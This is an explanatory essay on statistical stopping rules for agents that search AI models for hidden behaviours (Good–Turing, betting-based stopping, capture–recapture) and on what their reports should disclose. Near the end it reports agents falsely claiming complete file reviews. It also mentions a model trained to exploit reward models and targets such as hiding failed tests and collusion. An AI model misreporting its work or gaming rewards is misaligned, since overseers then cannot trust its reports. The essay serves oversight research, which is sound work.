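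Ecologists use these formulas to estimate how many species a survey missed. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied them to fuzzing, which tests software by automatically generating huge numbers of inputs. In one example, the fuzzer had found an estimated 77.6% of the paths it could reach through an image-processing program after 12 hours, 97.7% after a day and 99.7% after a week. A tester might reasonably have stopped after a day.

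Böhme also gives an example of why stopping at the first plateau can be a mistake. Ten minutes into a run, the fuzzer had covered 70.5% of the program's statements and was forecast to reach 71.7% five minutes later. It reached 83.3%, because it had found a productive kind of input and built on it. An agent that follows up its own discoveries can make similar jumps.

These estimates also cover only what the search can reach. Böhme compares this to a light trap, which does not catch insects that ignore light. An agent that prompts a model only in English could have a Good–Turing estimate near zero without ever having tested how the model behaves in Russian.

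#### Checking the estimate more than once

An operator who recalculates the estimate after every conversation and stops when it first looks low enough will tend to stop too early, because each check is another chance for a lucky result. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, designed a stopping rule that allows constant checking. It works like a series of bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some limit $u$. A bettor starts with 1 unit of money, which after $t$ sessions has become

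$$W_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1+\lambda(u-Z_i)\bigr).$$

Here $Z_i$ is 1 if session $i$ shows a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. With $u=0.1$ and $\lambda=1$, a session with no new failure multiplies the money by 1.1, and a new failure multiplies it by 0.1. As long as the true chance of a new failure is 10% or more, the bettor cannot expect to gain and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. Testing can therefore stop when the money reaches 20 units, which takes 32 sessions in a row without a new failure. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting times so that early discoveries do not ruin the bettor.

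Li and colleagues tried it on about 5,000 real coding-agent sessions, whose failures were sorted into 538 kinds. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to conclude that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%, which is still a loose limit. Using a cheap automated judge and checking only some of its labels cut the number of trusted labels to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943.

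The guarantee applies to tasks that resemble real use. Testers can oversample some kinds of task only if they know by how much, and they rarely can know this when an agent invents its own prompts. An operator could apply the rule to a random stream of conversations while the agent explores separately.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for how much harm a failure does. The operator can partly correct this by also counting severe failures separately. But no sample, however large, can rule out a failure too rare to appear in it, even a disastrous one.

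### Comparing what two agents found

Capture–recapture estimates a total from the overlap between two searches. Biologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and later see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. If the first search finds $n_1$ items, the second finds $n_2$ and they share $m$, the estimated total is

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

Suppose one agent finds 40 behaviours, another finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second agent found 60% of what the first one found. If its 30 findings are also 60% of all the behaviours, there are about 50 in total. Together the agents have found 46, so about four are missing.

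That conclusion requires the two searches to be independent, and two agents' searches rarely are. Suppose a model has 100 behaviours. Each agent has a 90% chance of finding any of the 30 obvious ones and a 10% chance of finding any of the 70 subtle ones. On average, each agent finds 34 behaviours, 25 of which the other also finds, so the estimated total is 46. The estimate misses more than half of the behaviours because the same ones are hard for both agents to find, even though neither copied the other. It also leaves out any behaviours that neither agent could find, for example because neither would ever mention AI legislation.

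False findings instead make the estimate too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) shows, for a simple case, that if one list is complete and correct and only 80% of the other is genuine, the estimate is 1.25 times too high. In the example, if the second agent's six unshared findings are all mistakes, the estimate falls from 50 to 40. Findings should therefore be verified before they are counted.

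Software engineers have tested the method on inspections, in which several people independently look for faults in the same document. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) used eight inspections by NASA professionals for which the true number of faults was known. The estimates were usually too low, and no version was accurate with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, the typical error of the best versions was between 5% and 16%. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also attribute such underestimates to assumptions that software work does not fully meet.

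Two agents are probably too few, and four copies of the same agent may not be much better. A good set might include one agent that only talks to the target model, one that reads its activations and one that searches its training data, with none of them seeing the others' results. Even these may miss the same things if the same language model runs them all.

The estimate itself does not show whether the logs tend to miss the same actions. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used three incomplete logs to estimate how many actions an agent had taken. When records went missing independently, the method's 95% intervals contained the true number about 95% of the time. Theodoro then made the other two logs lose 20% more of the actions that one log could not record. The intervals became hardly any wider but contained the true number only 18.7% of the time.

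Another version of the method uses planted behaviours. If an agent finds 8 of 10 planted behaviours and 16 natural ones, and both kinds are equally easy to find, there should be about 20 natural ones in total. Programmers tried this with inserted bugs, and Briand and colleagues cite the objection that inserted bugs are much easier to find than real ones. The same is probably true of planted behaviours, so 20 is better read as a minimum.

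### Has anyone tried this on interpretability agents?

Nobody seems to have applied these estimates to what interpretability agents find. The nearest work applies them to other language model output. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a form of Good–Turing to estimate how much unexpressed knowledge a model has, such as theorems it has not yet named. Theodoro mentions one project that used capture–recapture to estimate the completeness of a security audit by language models. In another project, which counted labelling errors, the intervals were correct but too wide to be more useful than a simple count.

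The operator needs a rule, before the search starts, for deciding which findings count as one behaviour. Marks and colleagues, for example, trained a model to please reward models, and it put chocolate in recipes and asked for tips. An agent could report these as two habits or as one motive. If it splits everything into small habits, more of them will appear only once, and the Good–Turing estimate will rise even though the model has not changed.

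That same model would make a good first test. Its makers trained it to act on 47 known preferences, so researchers could have several agents list its habits separately, calculate the estimates and compare them with 47. They would first have to check how many of the 47 the model shows. Until someone runs such a test, researchers have good reason to keep searching when an estimate is high, but only weak reason to stop when it is low.

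### What an agent's report should disclose

Readers can judge a decision to stop only if they know what the agent did, and they should not rely on the agent's own account of it. Smyth and colleagues gave twelve models long but feasible file-review tasks and asked them to describe the scope of their review. In 67.9% of runs, the agent read no distinctive line from at least one file. In 80.4% of those runs, it claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

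A program should therefore fill in the numbers from the logs, and the agent should explain only what the logs cannot show, such as why it dropped a target. An invented report might include this table:

| Target and its source | Runs | Result | Detection rate on planted cases | Why the search stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery (seed library) | 2 | Found | 19 of 20 | Found and confirmed |
| Hiding failed tests (incident report) | 10 | Not found | 6 of 20 | Reached the limit set in advance |
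| Colluding with another model (safety framework) | 0 | Not studied | Not tested | No test environment with a second model |

The second row is fairly good evidence that the problem is absent, because an agent that finds the planted version 30% of the time would miss it in ten straight attempts only about 3% of the time. A natural version may be harder to find, though. The third row provides no evidence about collusion, but if it were left out, a reader might assume that the agent had looked for collusion and found none.

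The report should also give the number of false alarms on models with nothing planted in them. It should say who wrote the list and chose the values of $w$, and whether the stopping rule changed during the search. If it estimates unseen behaviour, it should describe the conversations the estimate is based on and how much the agents had in common. If the agent dropped a severe risk because it lacked data or tools, the report should say so near the top, so that the person who decides what to fund next will see it.
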